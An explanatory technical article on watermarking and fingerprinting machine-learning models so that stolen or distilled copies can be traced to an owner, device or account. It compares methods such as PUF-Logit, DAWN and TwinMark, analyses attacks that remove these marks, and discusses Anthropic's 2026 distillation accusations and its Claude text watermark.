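| Most bits lost to fine-tuning | 2 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Most bits lost after resetting and retraining the last layer | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

At 47 seconds each, marking 10,000 copies would take about five and a half days on one machine, which is practical for a manufacturer. The loss of accuracy is harder to accept, because a drop of two percentage points would mean 20 more mistakes per 1,000 castings for honest customers. Leroux and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier method reduced accuracy by only about 0.1%, but it produced a single marked model.

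Lost bits can also make it harder to tell which camera the model came from. Suppose the maker assigns 30-bit codes to its 10,000 cameras at random. If three bits of a recovered code are wrong, there is about a 4% chance that some other camera matches it at least as well as the source camera. If six are wrong, as happened on MNIST and ImageNet when Leroux and colleagues retrained the model on deliberately misleading images, about seven other cameras should match at least as well. If ten are wrong, about 490 should. A 30-bit mark is therefore long enough to number the cameras but too short to identify the source reliably after the strongest attacks. Leroux and colleagues suggest adding redundant bits, which is sensible, but each bit needs another trigger image and may reduce accuracy further.

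For these attacks, Leroux and colleagues assume a well-equipped thief who can retrain the model on the original training data. A thief without that data can still add noise to the images. On ImageNet, enough noise reduced the share of correct bits to 50%, no better than guessing, but it also badly damaged the model's accuracy.

Noise could be a bigger problem for the maker. Leroux and colleagues assume that the owner can send digital images directly to the suspect model. A finished inspection camera may only take input through its lens, so the maker would have to display the trigger images on a screen for the camera to photograph. That changes the pixels, and a trigger image meant to lie near the border between two classes may not tolerate much change. The maker would need to test its trigger images through a real lens before relying on them.

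### Marking models already in apps

The methods so far assume that the owner can retrain its model, but many app developers ship a finished model in a format that only supports running it. *THEMIS* describes a tool that lets an app store mark such models without the developer's training data. It has four steps:

1. Extract the model from the app, reading it from memory if the app encrypts it.
2. Rebuild the model in a form that allows changes to its weights.
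3. Calculate new weights that contain the mark.
4. Put the marked model back into the app.

The second step is possible because TFLite, the most common format, has a published specification that describes how the file stores each value. The tool uses this specification to read the values into editable objects, then writes them to a new file.

The third step avoids training by solving an equation. A classifier's final layer multiplies its inputs, T, by its weights, W, and adds constants, b, to produce the logits. The tool stamps a small pattern onto some images, runs them through the model and swaps two of each image's logits. If a sound casting with the pattern scores 4.1 for "sound" and 1.3 for "scratched", the tool reverses the two scores. Calling the altered logits S, it then calculates new weights:

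W′ = T⁺ × (S − b)

T⁺ is a generalised inverse of T, which gives the closest fit if no exact solution exists. With the new weights, the model should classify a sound casting as "scratched" whenever the pattern is present.

When the store had plenty of suitable images, the mark worked on 93% to 99% of stamped images and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the store had none, the tool built substitutes from AI-generated pictures. The mark then worked on about 85% of stamped images, but accuracy fell by as much as 12.8 points, which is too much for most products.

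The researchers also tried the tool on 403 Android apps and marked 327 of them, or 81%. The failures came from apps that resisted repackaging or used unfamiliar decryption routines. The researchers counted an app as a success if it kept running and responded to the pattern as intended, so the 81% doesn't measure how well the marked apps still did their ordinary work. The tool also marked two small text classifiers, which recognised more than 85% of the marked samples.

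These marks identify a model's owner but not the device it came from, and the test of a suspect model only shows whether at least 40% of stamped images produce the prearranged answer. A store could try to give each customer a different pattern, since marking one of the apps took only 49 seconds. But it would then have to try every customer's pattern on a suspect model. Leroux and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same trigger images for every copy.

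*THEMIS* does not test fine-tuning or pruning, arguing that the format prevents them. This is unconvincing because the tool's own second step makes the weights editable. A thief who can do the same could at least prune the model.

### Why distillation usually removes the mark

Distillation trains a student model to copy a teacher's outputs, and many different sets of weights can produce the same outputs. Suppose a model multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. A teacher with weights 2 and 3 multiplies the input by 6, and so does a student with weights 6 and 1. If the secret row is +1, −1, the teacher's projection is 2 − 3 = −1, which reads as 0. The student's is 6 − 1 = 5, which reads as 1, so the student has the wrong bit even though its outputs match the teacher's exactly.

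The student's training has no penalty involving the secret matrix, so nothing pushes its projections towards the camera's identifier. About half the bits should match by chance (64 in a 128-bit mark). If the student has a different architecture, the maker may not have a matching list of weights to project.

An owner wants a weight mark that hardly affects the model's answers, but a student model learns only from those answers. The less the mark affects them, the less of it the student can pick up.

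The mark may still survive distillation if the thief uses the original weights as the student's starting point, because distillation then resembles fine-tuning. A thief who wants to remove the mark would do better to start from random weights.

Marks in the model's answers are more likely to survive distillation, because the student learns from those answers, but they can still be lost. A thief who photographs ordinary castings will rarely record how the camera responds to anything like a trigger image, so the student would learn little about such images and could answer them differently from the teacher. Leroux and colleagues list distillation among the known attacks on watermarks but do not test it.

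*THEMIS* reports that its marks remained detectable after three attacks that rebuild a model from its outputs, including distillation. This is encouraging for proving ownership, which only requires the pattern to work on 40% of stamped images. Identifying a device requires much more, because the rebuilt model must inherit enough individual bits to distinguish one camera from 9,999 others.

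## Marking the outputs so that a distilled model inherits the device's identity

Lyu and colleagues add a device-specific pattern to the teacher's logits to get a device mark into a student model. *PDF* introduced this method, PUF-Logit, in February 2026. In September, *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting* extended it to more kinds of model, using keys from a real chip, though only one.

Before PUF-Logit, owners could mark a model's outputs, but not differently for each device. In *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation* (2022), Charette, Chu and colleagues added a faint wave to the score of one class. A student model trained on the marked scores showed a wave of the same frequency, which helped prove ownership. PUF-Logit replaces the wave with constants that encode a camera's key.

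### Turning a key into offsets

The camera reads its key from its physical unclonable function (PUF) and adds one offset to each logit:

δᵢ = ε × (1 − 2kᵢ)

Here kᵢ is bit i of the key and ε is the strength of the mark. A 0 bit raises its logit by ε, and a 1 bit lowers it by ε. The offsets are the same for every image.

Suppose the inspection camera sorts castings into five classes, its key is 10110, and ε is 0.05. The table follows the output for one sound casting from the camera to a thief's student model and back to the maker.

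| | Sound | Scratched | Cracked | Porous | Misshapen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean logit | 4.10 | 1.30 | −0.60 | −1.20 | −2.00 |
| Offset | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Camera's output | 4.05 | 1.35 | −0.65 | −1.25 | −1.95 |
| Student's output | 4.02 | 1.37 | −0.63 | −1.19 | −1.93 |
| Student minus clean | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.03 | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| Recovered bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

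The camera still classifies the casting as sound. Offsets of this size can change the classification only when the two highest logits are within 0.1 of each other.

In the February version, the thief trains the student to minimise the mean squared error between its logits and the camera's. The student's other errors vary from casting to casting, but the offsets don't, so the student can reduce its error by learning them. It can learn them just by adjusting the constants that its final layer adds to the logits. A student with a quite different architecture usually has such constants too, which is a good reason to expect the mark to pass between architectures.

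### Recovering the key

To trace a student, the maker needs a clean copy of the teacher and the enrolment registry. Recovery works as follows:

1. The maker runs the same images through the suspect model and the clean teacher, and subtracts the teacher's logits from the suspect's.
2. A small neural network, the decoder, estimates the probability that each bit is 1. The maker reads a probability of at least one half as a 1.
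3. The maker compares the resulting string with every key in the registry and picks the key that differs in the fewest bits.

In the table, a simple check of the sign replaces the decoder. It gives 10100, with the fourth bit wrong. Suppose the registry lists camera A as 10110, camera B as 01101 and camera C as 11011. The recovered string differs from these in one, three and four bits, so the maker correctly names camera A. If the second and third bits had been wrong instead, the string would have been 11010. That differs from camera C's string in only one bit, so the maker would have wrongly named camera C.

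Lyu and colleagues train the decoder on simulated students, because using real ones would mean distilling a new student for every key. To simulate a student, they draw random teacher logits, add the offsets for a known key, add random noise to represent the student's errors, and then subtract the teacher logits. The decoder learns to predict the key from what remains.

The random teacher logits cancel in that subtraction, leaving only the offsets and the noise. With one bit per logit and independent noise of equal size, checking the sign would work as well as any decoder. But a real student's errors aren't independent. If it confuses scratches with cracks, it will tend to get both logits wrong together. The simulation therefore can't show that the method works, and it has to be tested on real students.

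### The February results

Lyu and colleagues distilled small image classifiers and averaged each result over 100 trials with different leaking devices. They report the bit error rate, which is the share of recovered bits that are wrong, and the frame error rate, which is the share of recovered keys with any wrong bit. On CIFAR-10, with 10-bit keys, the final results were:

| Strength ε | Bit error rate | Frame error rate | Student accuracy |
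|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | – | – | 82.4% |
| 0.01 | 24% | 55% | 81.6% |
| 0.02 | 6% | 15% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 81.2% |

Comparing the decoder's output with the registry corrects many of the decoder's errors. At a strength of 0.02, the decoder alone got at least one bit wrong in 75% of the keys, and the comparison reduced this to 15%. The correction is easier when the registry holds few keys, because they can lie further apart.

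The method also recovered every key at a strength of 0.05 on versions of the data with 20 and 50 classes. Student accuracy fell from 64.2% to 62.0% with 20 classes and did not fall with 50. But at a strength of 0.1, accuracy with 50 classes varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 9.25 percentage points.

These are good results for such a simple mark, though no failures in 100 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. The accuracy figures also describe only the student, which is the thief's model. An honest customer's camera runs the marked teacher, and the figures don't measure how many more castings it misjudges because of the offsets.

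The simulated PUF errors were probably also too easy, because Lyu and colleagues flipped the bits separately for each image in a batch. Over many images, a 5% error rate shrinks the average offset by only 10%, since the wrong sign appears 5% of the time and cancels part of the right one. A real camera in a hot factory might misread the same bit all day, and a student trained on that day's outputs would learn the wrong bit at full strength.

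### Packing several bits into one logit

With one bit per logit, a five-class camera has only 32 possible keys, which is far too few for 10,000 cameras. Lyu and colleagues therefore let each logit carry several bits by using more than two sizes of offset. They read each group of bits as a whole number U, positive or negative, and set the offset to ε × (U + 0.5). For three bits and ε = 0.4, this gives:

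| Bits | U | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| 011 | 3 | +1.4 |
| 010 | 2 | +1.0 |
| 001 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 000 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 111 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 110 | −2 | −0.6 |
| 101 | −3 | −1.0 |
| 100 | −4 | −1.4 |

Ten logits with three bits each allow about a billion keys. Five logits allow 32,768, which is enough to number 10,000 cameras but leaves little room for misread bits. To carry a 45-bit PUF response, five logits would need nine bits each, or 512 offsets per logit. A camera that only distinguishes sound castings from flawed ones has two logits, so it is a poor candidate for this kind of mark.

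The table doesn't match Lyu and colleagues' September formula, which sets the distance between neighbouring offsets at 2ε/(2ᵉ − 1) for *e* bits per logit. With three bits and ε = 0.4, the formula gives a distance of about 0.11 and keeps every offset within ±0.4. In the table, which appears in both papers, neighbouring offsets are 0.4 apart and reach ±1.4.

Under the formula, encoding more bits puts the offsets closer together, which makes them harder to read. Under the table's rule, the spacing between offsets stays the same but the offsets get larger, which reduces accuracy.

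The results for longer keys favour the formula, but they don't settle which rule Lyu and colleagues used. On CIFAR-10, a strength of 0.05 was enough to recover every 10-bit key. With 20 bits, 32% of the keys were wrong at 0.1 and recovery became reliable at 0.2, while 30 bits required 0.4. Under the formula, the three sufficient strengths correspond to distances of 0.10, 0.13 and 0.11. These distances are similar, as one would expect if the students' errors are about the same size each time.

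The accuracy results suggest the opposite. With 30-bit keys, the standard deviation of accuracy reached 16.54 points, which the table's larger offsets would easily explain. Suppose a camera's key puts 100 on "sound" and 011 on "scratched". The sound casting's logits of 4.1 and 1.3 then both become 2.7, so the two verdicts tie. Another camera's key might leave the gap unchanged or widen it. Two customers who bought the same product would get different quality, and a student model would inherit the quality of the camera it learned from. Average accuracy would hide this, so a maker would have to test the worst keys and reject them.

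The order of the bits in the table could also be better. The offsets +0.2 and −0.2 are neighbours, but their bits are 000 and 111, so a small error across zero flips all three bits. Communications engineers usually avoid this with a Gray code, which orders the bits so that neighbours differ in only one. Using one here would add no overhead and should make the comparison with the registry more reliable.

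### Students with a different architecture

The September tests include teachers and students of different types. A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes an image by combining information from small patches, while a transformer compares all parts of the image with one another. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, rather than choosing a class. Other software can then compare or search the embeddings, which is how face recognition often works.

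| Teacher and student | Data | Frame error rate at a weak setting | Smallest tested ε with no errors | Unmarked student | Marked student at that ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder to encoder | CIFAR-10 | 25% at 0.005 | 0.01 | error of 0.00745 | error of 0.00711 |
| Transformer to CNN | CIFAR-20 | 43.75% at 0.05 | 0.10 | 70.81% | 70.83% |
| CNN to transformer | CIFAR-20 | 50% at 0.05 | 0.09 | 50.74% | 50.18% |
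| CNN to CNN | CIFAR-50 | 45% at 0.02 | 0.05 | 52.40% | 53.17% |

The mark passed between architectures in both directions with hardly any loss of accuracy, which is consistent with the argument about the final layer's constants. On 20 classes it needed about twice the strength that had worked between two CNNs in February. The change of architecture may be responsible, but Lyu and colleagues also used a different training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. The rate of 43.75% would fit seven failures in 16 trials. If there were only 16 trials, a result of no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 17%.

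These are also small models working on tiny photographs. The CNN teacher in the third row has about 3.5 million weights. Its student has about 390,000 and classifies only half the photographs correctly. Nothing suggests that the mark would fail on a larger model, but the same strengths may not be enough.

For an encoder, the key can be shorter than the output. The test used a 50-bit key and an embedding of 64 numbers, with a projection matrix spreading the bits over all 64. In further tests, Lyu and colleagues found recovery most reliable when the key was at least 95% as long as the output. They suggest that shorter keys are less distinct from one another. That would explain why the comparison with the registry failed more often with shorter keys, but not why the decoder also got more bits wrong. The projection gives each bit the same total signal regardless of key length, so the problem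 may be in the decoder. If so, a maker could get better results from short keys by reversing the projection directly.

### What the thief chooses to copy

The thief decides how to train the student, and some methods copy the offsets more fully than others. In February the student imitated the logits directly. The September classifiers were trained with a more common method, in which the student imitates the teacher's probabilities and also learns from the correct labels. Both models divide their logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

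Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so, as Karim, Feigl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, the probabilities determine the logits only up to a common shift. The keys 00000 and 11111 would therefore produce identical probabilities. Other unbalanced keys lose part of their signal. For example, with the key 11110 and a strength of 0.05, the average offset is −0.03, and removing it leaves the four 1s with offsets of only −0.02. A maker that assigns its codes can choose balanced ones, but a maker that uses PUF responses has to accept what the chips produce or discard some of them.

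*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) showed that imitating probabilities at a high temperature is equivalent to imitating logits, provided that each model's logits average zero. *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2021) found that the student's average logit drifts away from zero. The maker should therefore subtract each model's average logit before comparing the models' logits. Kim and colleagues also showed that at very low temperatures the student learns little more than which class the teacher ranks first. Such a student would pick up little of the mark.

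A thief has a reason to train the student to imitate logits directly, even though this method copies the mark best, because it can also produce a more accurate student. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests on 100 classes, a small student reached 75.54% accuracy this way, compared with 72.90% when it imitated probabilities at a temperature of 1 and 72.68% when it had no teacher.

But the thief can train a student model only on what the camera outputs. Many inspection cameras would output just a verdict, and an offset of 0.05 changes the verdict only in very close cases, so a student trained on verdicts would inherit almost none of the mark. Even a camera that displays whole percentages hides most of it. For the casting in the worked example, the clean logits give 93%, 6%, 1%, 0% and 0%, and the marked logits change only the first figure, to 92%.

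Other output marks have the same weakness. *MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that its ownership mark did not survive when the thief saw only labels, and that students trained on labels alone generally perform worse. *Distillation-Resistant Watermarking for Model Protection in NLP* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2022) describes an ownership mark for text models designed for both labels and probabilities, so the problem may be solvable. A maker could also avoid the problem by having the camera report detailed scores, but that would help the thief make a better copy.

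### Independent evidence on inheritance

Tests by Karim and colleagues suggest that a mark an owner adds to a finished model may not carry over to students distilled from it. Their method, TwinMark, trains the teacher with a 64-bit ownership mark already in its logits. They detected the mark in all ten students that imitated the teacher's probabilities on a set of 100 classes, but in only two of ten when they added the logit mark after training the teacher. They also retested the wave that Charette and colleagues add to one class, and detected it in nine of ten teachers but none of their students.

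These failures are relevant to PUF-Logit, which also adds its offsets after training. They don't show that it would fail too, because TwinMark's pattern changes from class to class, so a student has to learn 100 versions of it. PUF-Logit's student has to learn only one set of constants, which is much easier, but a mark that simple is also easier to remove.

### Attempts to remove the mark

Lyu and colleagues tested whether further training would remove the mark from the encoder student. They attached a second network that rebuilds the image from the embedding, and trained the two together to rebuild images. After 50 epochs on CIFAR-10, they still traced every student to the right key. After 50 epochs on STL-10, a different set of photographs, about 6% of the bits were wrong and they traced about 90% of the students. Training for 25 epochs or fewer did no serious damage to the mark with either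 dataset.

They argue that 50 epochs is as much training as the teacher needed, so a thief would have to spend about as much as an honest developer. That comparison covers only computing. The maker of an inspection camera probably spends far more on collecting castings and having experts label them, and this fine-tuning needs no labels.

The test is also mild because the second network can adapt to a constant offset in the embedding, so removing the offset would do little to reduce the loss. Fine-tuning a classifier on correctly labelled castings could be more damaging, because any offset that causes wrong verdicts would increase the loss.

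In another test, Lyu and colleagues added random noise to the embedding. At the highest noise level they still traced about 70% of the students, while the similarity between the original and rebuilt images fell from about 60% to 54%. If the noise is new for every image, the maker can reduce its effect by averaging over more images, and so might trace more than 70%. Averaging would not help if the thief added the same random numbers every time.

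Karim and colleagues tried harsher methods on TwinMark's students. Resetting the final layer and retraining the whole network removed the logit mark from all ten students. Three other methods did the same, but a fifth removed it from none. The successful methods lowered accuracy by about 12 to 19 points, which few thieves would accept. But students of unmarked teachers lost as much, so the loss came from the methods being crude, and a more careful thief might remove the mark with less damage to accuracy. PUF-Logit's offsets could be largely in the final layer, so resetting that layer would be an obvious test for it.

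### A thief who knows about the offsets

Lyu and colleagues assume that the thief passes on the mark without knowing it, and neither paper tests a thief who understands the method. Their results suggest an easy attack for such a thief.

In the test with a transformer teacher and a CNN student, a strength of 0.10 was enough to recover every key. A strength of 0.25 left accuracy at 70.78%, against 70.81% with no mark. A thief with a student marked at 0.10 could therefore toss a coin for each class to decide whether to add 0.25 to its logit or subtract 0.25 from it. The combined offset would have a size of 0.15 or 0.35, and its sign would depend only on the coin. About half the bits the maker recovered would be wrong, so the closest key in the registry could belong to any camera.

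The attack needs no training, no images and no knowledge of the key. It would probably reduce accuracy only slightly, since the offsets are not much larger than ones that did no measurable harm. The thief doesn't have to know the camera has a mark, and could do this to every stolen model as a precaution. Nobody appears to have tried it on PUF-Logit, but the arithmetic is simple enough that a maker should assume it works. A stronger mark would help only until the offsets began to make the camera's own predictions worse.

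A better defence would be to make the pattern depend on the image, so that no single set of constants cancels it. TwinMark does something like this by reversing a different set of signs for each class. To read the mark, the owner undoes the reversals and combines the classes, which should largely cancel any constant that the thief added. Karim and colleagues excluded attempts to overwrite their mark from the study, so this defence also needs testing.

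TwinMark's 64-bit mark could also be long enough for tracing. Students distilled from the marked teacher typically had about seven bits wrong. If a maker gave 10,000 cameras random 64-bit codes, the chance that any other camera would match a recovered code as well as the right one would be less than one in a million. But the marking lowered the teacher's accuracy by 1.3 points, and a maker might have to train every camera's model separately, because the version added after training did badly. With only ten classes, the logit mark failed in all five students, so an inspection camera with five classes would need a different method.

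### A copied model file may have no mark

In the September design, the camera adds the offsets while it runs, so a thief who runs the copied weights on another computer gets logits without the offsets, and a student distilled from those logits does not learn the key. Karim and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in TwinMark, where a thief who has the weights can leave out the logit mark.

Lyu and colleagues' approach can trace a stolen model when the thief distils a student from a working camera, or copies the software along with the key and the step that uses it to add the offsets. It doesn't cover a bare copy of the weights, so their claim in February that it allows "traceability of any leaked or cloned model" is too broad.

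The maker could partly close this gap by adding the offsets to the final layer's constants before shipping, which would leave the camera's outputs unchanged. But the PUF would then no longer protect the key, and the thief could alter the constants directly. It would be safer to put a separate device mark in the weights to identify copied files, and to keep the offsets for identifying distilled models. Both marks should point to the same registry entry.

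### Getting comparable outputs from the suspect model

The maker needs to query the student and get answers detailed enough to compare with the clean teacher's, but it doesn't need the thief's hardware or the student's weights. If a rival sells a camera that shows only "pass" or "fail", the maker learns almost nothing from it. White-box access would solve this, because the maker could run the model itself and read the logits that the camera reduces to "pass" or "fail".

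The rival's model must also keep the original classes. If the rival merges "scratched" and "cracked" into "damaged", the maker can no longer recover a separate offset for each. If the rival replaces the final layer to detect a new set of flaws, the old logits no longer exist.

Even with the same classes, the two models may use different scales. Suppose a student's logits are all 10% larger than the teacher's, which changes none of its verdicts. For the sound casting, the difference in the first logit is then 0.41, about eight times the offset the maker is looking for. Averaging over a balanced set of castings would cancel some of this difference, and the maker could estimate the scale and correct for it. The decoder was trained on simulated students with no such differences in scale, so it can't be expected to correct for them on its own.

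Encoders are even more vulnerable, because software that compares embeddings usually depends on the angles between them, not the individual numbers. A thief can rotate every embedding in the same way without changing those angles. Karim and colleagues did this to ten students that had inherited TwinMark's embedding mark and could no longer detect the mark in any of them. Undoing the rotation by aligning a stolen model with the owner's restored detection, but it also flagged every unmarked model. PUF-Logit reads an encoder's mark by subtracting one list of numbers from another, so a rotation would probably defeat it too.

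## Tracing a model copied through a query service to the customer's account

Suppose the maker moves the classifier from its cameras to its own servers. Customers upload photographs of castings and get back verdicts. Nobody outside the company has the weights, so a customer who wants to copy the model has to distil it, and the maker has to identify the account whose queries were used to make the copy. Hosting the model helps the maker because it sees every query, knows which account sent it, and can alter an answer before sending it.

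A query service could add different logit offsets for each account, as PUF-Logit does for each camera. But a thief with two accounts could send the same image from both and see that the scores differ. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by giving everyone the same answer to the same image and making a few of those answers wrong.

### Wrong answers chosen with a secret key

For each image, DAWN works as follows:

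1. The service computes a hash from the image and a secret key. This is a 256-bit number that looks random but is always the same for the same image and key.
2. If the first 128 bits, read as a number, fall below a cut-off, the service alters its answer. The cut-off determines what share of images this affects.
3. The other 128 bits determine how the service shuffles the highest class probabilities. A sound casting might come back as "cracked" with 93% probability.
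4. The service adds the image and its wrong answer to a list for that account.

The thief doesn't know which answers are wrong, so the student model memorises them along with the rest. To trace a student model, the maker runs it on the images in each account's list and looks for a list where it repeats at least half of the wrong answers.

The lists differ only because customers send different images. If two customers upload the same public photographs, their lists will be identical and the maker can't tell which customer trained the student. Factories that photograph their own castings should rarely send the same images, but a thief who obtained another customer's photographs could send them to the service and cast suspicion on that customer.

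The lists also have to be long enough. Szyller and colleagues assume that an unrelated model with m classes matches each wrong answer with probability 1/m. For a list of n images on which the maker tolerates a share e of disagreements, the chance of a false match is:

P = Σ C(n, i) × ((m − 1)/m)ⁱ × (1/m)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to e × n, rounded down

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from n. With five classes, 20 images and e = 0.5, P is about 0.26%, which would produce about 26 false matches among 10,000 accounts. With 100 images per list, the chance of any false match among the 10,000 drops to about one in five million.

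Szyller and colleagues planned for a million accounts and a far stricter limit, which required 109 wrong answers for a classifier with ten classes and 27 for one with 256. They calculated that the service would have to alter 0.03% to 0.43% of its answers, based on the number of queries known attacks need. They then distilled students from six protected classifiers. The students repeated 71% to 100% of the wrong answers, and five of the six were about as accurate as students of unprotected classifiers. These tests measured how well each student had learned its own list, so the claim that the lists distinguish between accounts is supported mainly by the formula.

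Honest customers also get the wrong answers. At 0.4%, the service would give deliberately wrong answers for four castings in every 1,000, which would be hard to justify if the castings were brake parts. The maker could alter only the answers for sound castings. The mark would then cause customers to discard some good parts, but never to pass a cracked one.

### How a thief can avoid learning the wrong answers

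A thief can use training methods that discourage memorisation. In one test by Szyller and colleagues, a small ten-class student learned only 25% of 250 wrong answers but still reached 77% accuracy, close to the 79% from ordinary training. They suggest accepting a 20% match in such cases. That may be enough to prove ownership, but by their formula one or two innocent accounts in a million would also reach this threshold. The true number is probably lower, because a good student classifies most images correctly and so rarely matches the wrong answers on an innocent account's list.

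A thief with unlimited images could also remove the wrong answers without reducing accuracy, by fine-tuning the student or distilling a second student from it. Szyller and colleagues think most thieves are unlikely to have unlimited images, but a rival with its own foundry might.

A thief can also send several slightly altered versions of each image and average the answers. *Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested this against DAWN with three versions per image. The share of wrong answers that a CIFAR-10 student repeated fell from 49% to 6%, while its accuracy stayed at about 85%. The 49% understates how well DAWN worked without averaging, because the paper assumed that half of all queries came from honest customers and apparently tested the student on the wrong answers given to all customers.

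DAWN defends against this by grouping similar images before computing the hash. In a test on handwritten digits, the grouping kept the altered answers consistent in more than 85% of cases when the changes to the images were small. Xu and colleagues don't mention this step in their description of DAWN, so their result may overstate the weakness. A maker would have to test the grouping on its own castings.

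### Many accounts with one owner

If a thief spreads the queries over many accounts, the wrong answers still reach the student, because they don't depend on who asks, but each account's list is shorter. Suppose the thief needs 100,000 queries and the service alters 0.1% of its answers. A single account would have about 100 wrong answers on its list, while 20 accounts would have about five each. With five classes, an unrelated list of five matches by chance about 6% of the time, so nearly 600 innocent accounts would match among the maker's 10,000 suspects.

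Szyller and colleagues propose altering more answers, in proportion to the number of accounts the thief might use. For their 256-class classifier, the service could handle 35 accounts while altering less than 1% of its answers. Each of the 35 lists should then match, which would let the owner identify all 35 accounts. They support this with argument and calculation but report no experiment.

The scheme's designers assume that a thief will use at most a few tens of accounts. To keep the number down, they recommend that the service require a verified phone number or credit card and link accounts by internet address and query patterns. If a thief has thousands of accounts, the scheme therefore depends on the service's ordinary records.

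### Stronger marks that identify only the owner

Later researchers have made marks that survive distillation better than DAWN's, but these marks are the same for every account. Neural Honeytrace, like DAWN, alters answers as the service sends them. The owner first makes trigger images by combining pictures from two classes, and picks a target class for them. When a query arrives, the service measures how closely its features resemble those of the triggers. The closer the resemblance, the more the service shifts the logits towards the target class, and it sometimes replaces the answer entirely. The student is never trained on a trigger, but it learns that images resembling one tend to belong to the target class. The owner can later query the student with the triggers and count how often it returns the target class.

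Xu and colleagues report that this cuts the average number of samples needed for an ownership claim in the worst case from 12,000 to 200. In their formula, that number is inversely proportional to the square of the mark's success rate, so a 60-fold reduction means the success rate is nearly eight times as high. In ten attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the success rate averaged 59% and never fell below 37%. A thief who had examples of both the original and the altered answers reduced it to 12%, but the thief's student model was only 64% accurate.

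*DeepTracer* trains its mark into the teacher instead. Each trigger combines shrunken images from four classes that together represent the classifier's whole task, so a student that learns the task should also learn how to respond to the triggers. The owner keeps the 2,000 triggers that work best on a trial student and treats a success rate of 20% as proof of copying. When the thief saw only the top class, the rate ranged from 31.5% to 100% across nine tests, with the lowest rate coming from a student whose 14% accuracy made it too poor to be worth selling.

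To identify accounts with *DeepTracer*, an owner would have to train a separate teacher for each account. Training each teacher takes 200 passes through the training data, so this is impractical for 10,000 accounts.

Neural Honeytrace would be easier to adapt because it needs no retraining. The service could use the same triggers for every account, as Leroux and colleagues do for devices. Five classes form ten pairs. For each pair, the service could shift an account's answers towards one of the other three classes or leave them alone, which gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible codes. The maker could read any account's code from the same ten sets of triggers, with perhaps 200 queries for each set.

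Nobody appears to have tested this. Triggers that share a class would resemble each other, so a student might confuse them. Ten marks would probably reduce accuracy more than one would. Different accounts would also get different answers to the same image, so a thief with several accounts could again compare the answers or blend the accounts' codes.

### How a mark in text could reach a student

A language model writes text one word at a time, choosing each from a list of likely candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", the words "grey" and "overcast" might be equally likely, and the model picks between them using a random number. A text watermark replaces that random number with one calculated from a secret key and the few preceding words. The result might be "grey" after one phrase and "overcast" after another, so a reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can check whether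 a long text follows the pattern.

A student learns to predict each word from the words before it. If the teacher usually writes "grey" after a certain phrase because of the key, the student should learn to do the same. It can learn this only for phrases that occur often enough in its training text, so it will follow the pattern less closely than the teacher.

A weak pattern may still be detectable, because the owner can have the student generate as much text as needed. Suppose the student matches the key on 52% of two-way choices, where chance would give 50%. Over 10,000 independent choices, that is four standard deviations above chance, which an unmarked model would reach about once in 30,000 tests.

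Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, announced a mark of this type in August 2026 to comply with the European Union's AI Act, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026). The mark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text method and cannot be traced to a person, organisation or chat, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). It is therefore an ownership mark. Anthropic does not discuss whether student models inherit it.

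An inherited mark would not even prove copying, because people publish text written by Claude, and a developer who trains a model on public web pages could pick up the pattern without ever querying Claude. The mark is also weaker in computer code, which allows less choice of wording. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes the mark, so a thief could have another model paraphrase the answers before training on them. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that text from six older models may not reliably carry the mark if the customer changes certain settings for how the model picks words.

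Giving each account a separate key would make this roughly equivalent to a device mark. Testing 24,000 keys instead of one would require only about twice as much text for the same confidence. Splitting the queries between accounts would be a much bigger problem, because different keys would make different words more likely after the same phrase. If a thief used 100 accounts equally, each key's advantage might shrink from two percentage points to 0.02 percentage points, and the owner would need about 100 million word choices to detect it.

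### What Anthropic's accusation rested on

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude and using them to improve their own models. Fortune (2026) reported this as an allegation. Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence", and described the evidence:

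| | DeepSeek | Moonshot AI | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | over 150,000 | over 3.4 million | over 13 million |
| Abilities targeted | reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies | reasoning, coding, use of tools and computers, vision | coding and use of tools |
| Evidence described | synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata that led to specific researchers | request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff | request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched public product plans |

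Request metadata is the information that accompanies a query, other than its text. Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. This evidence all came from the accounts and their traffic. Anthropic cited nothing recovered from the accused companies' models, and it didn't announce its text watermark until six months later.

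The watermark might not have helped much anyway. All three campaigns targeted work such as coding or reasoning, and code carries less of the watermark than ordinary prose. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers, and a student model trained on grades wouldn't learn Claude's choice of words.

### Combining logs with marks

Account logs can help before a stolen model exists, while a mark can't provide evidence until the owner has access to the student model. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw nearly half of the campaign's traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

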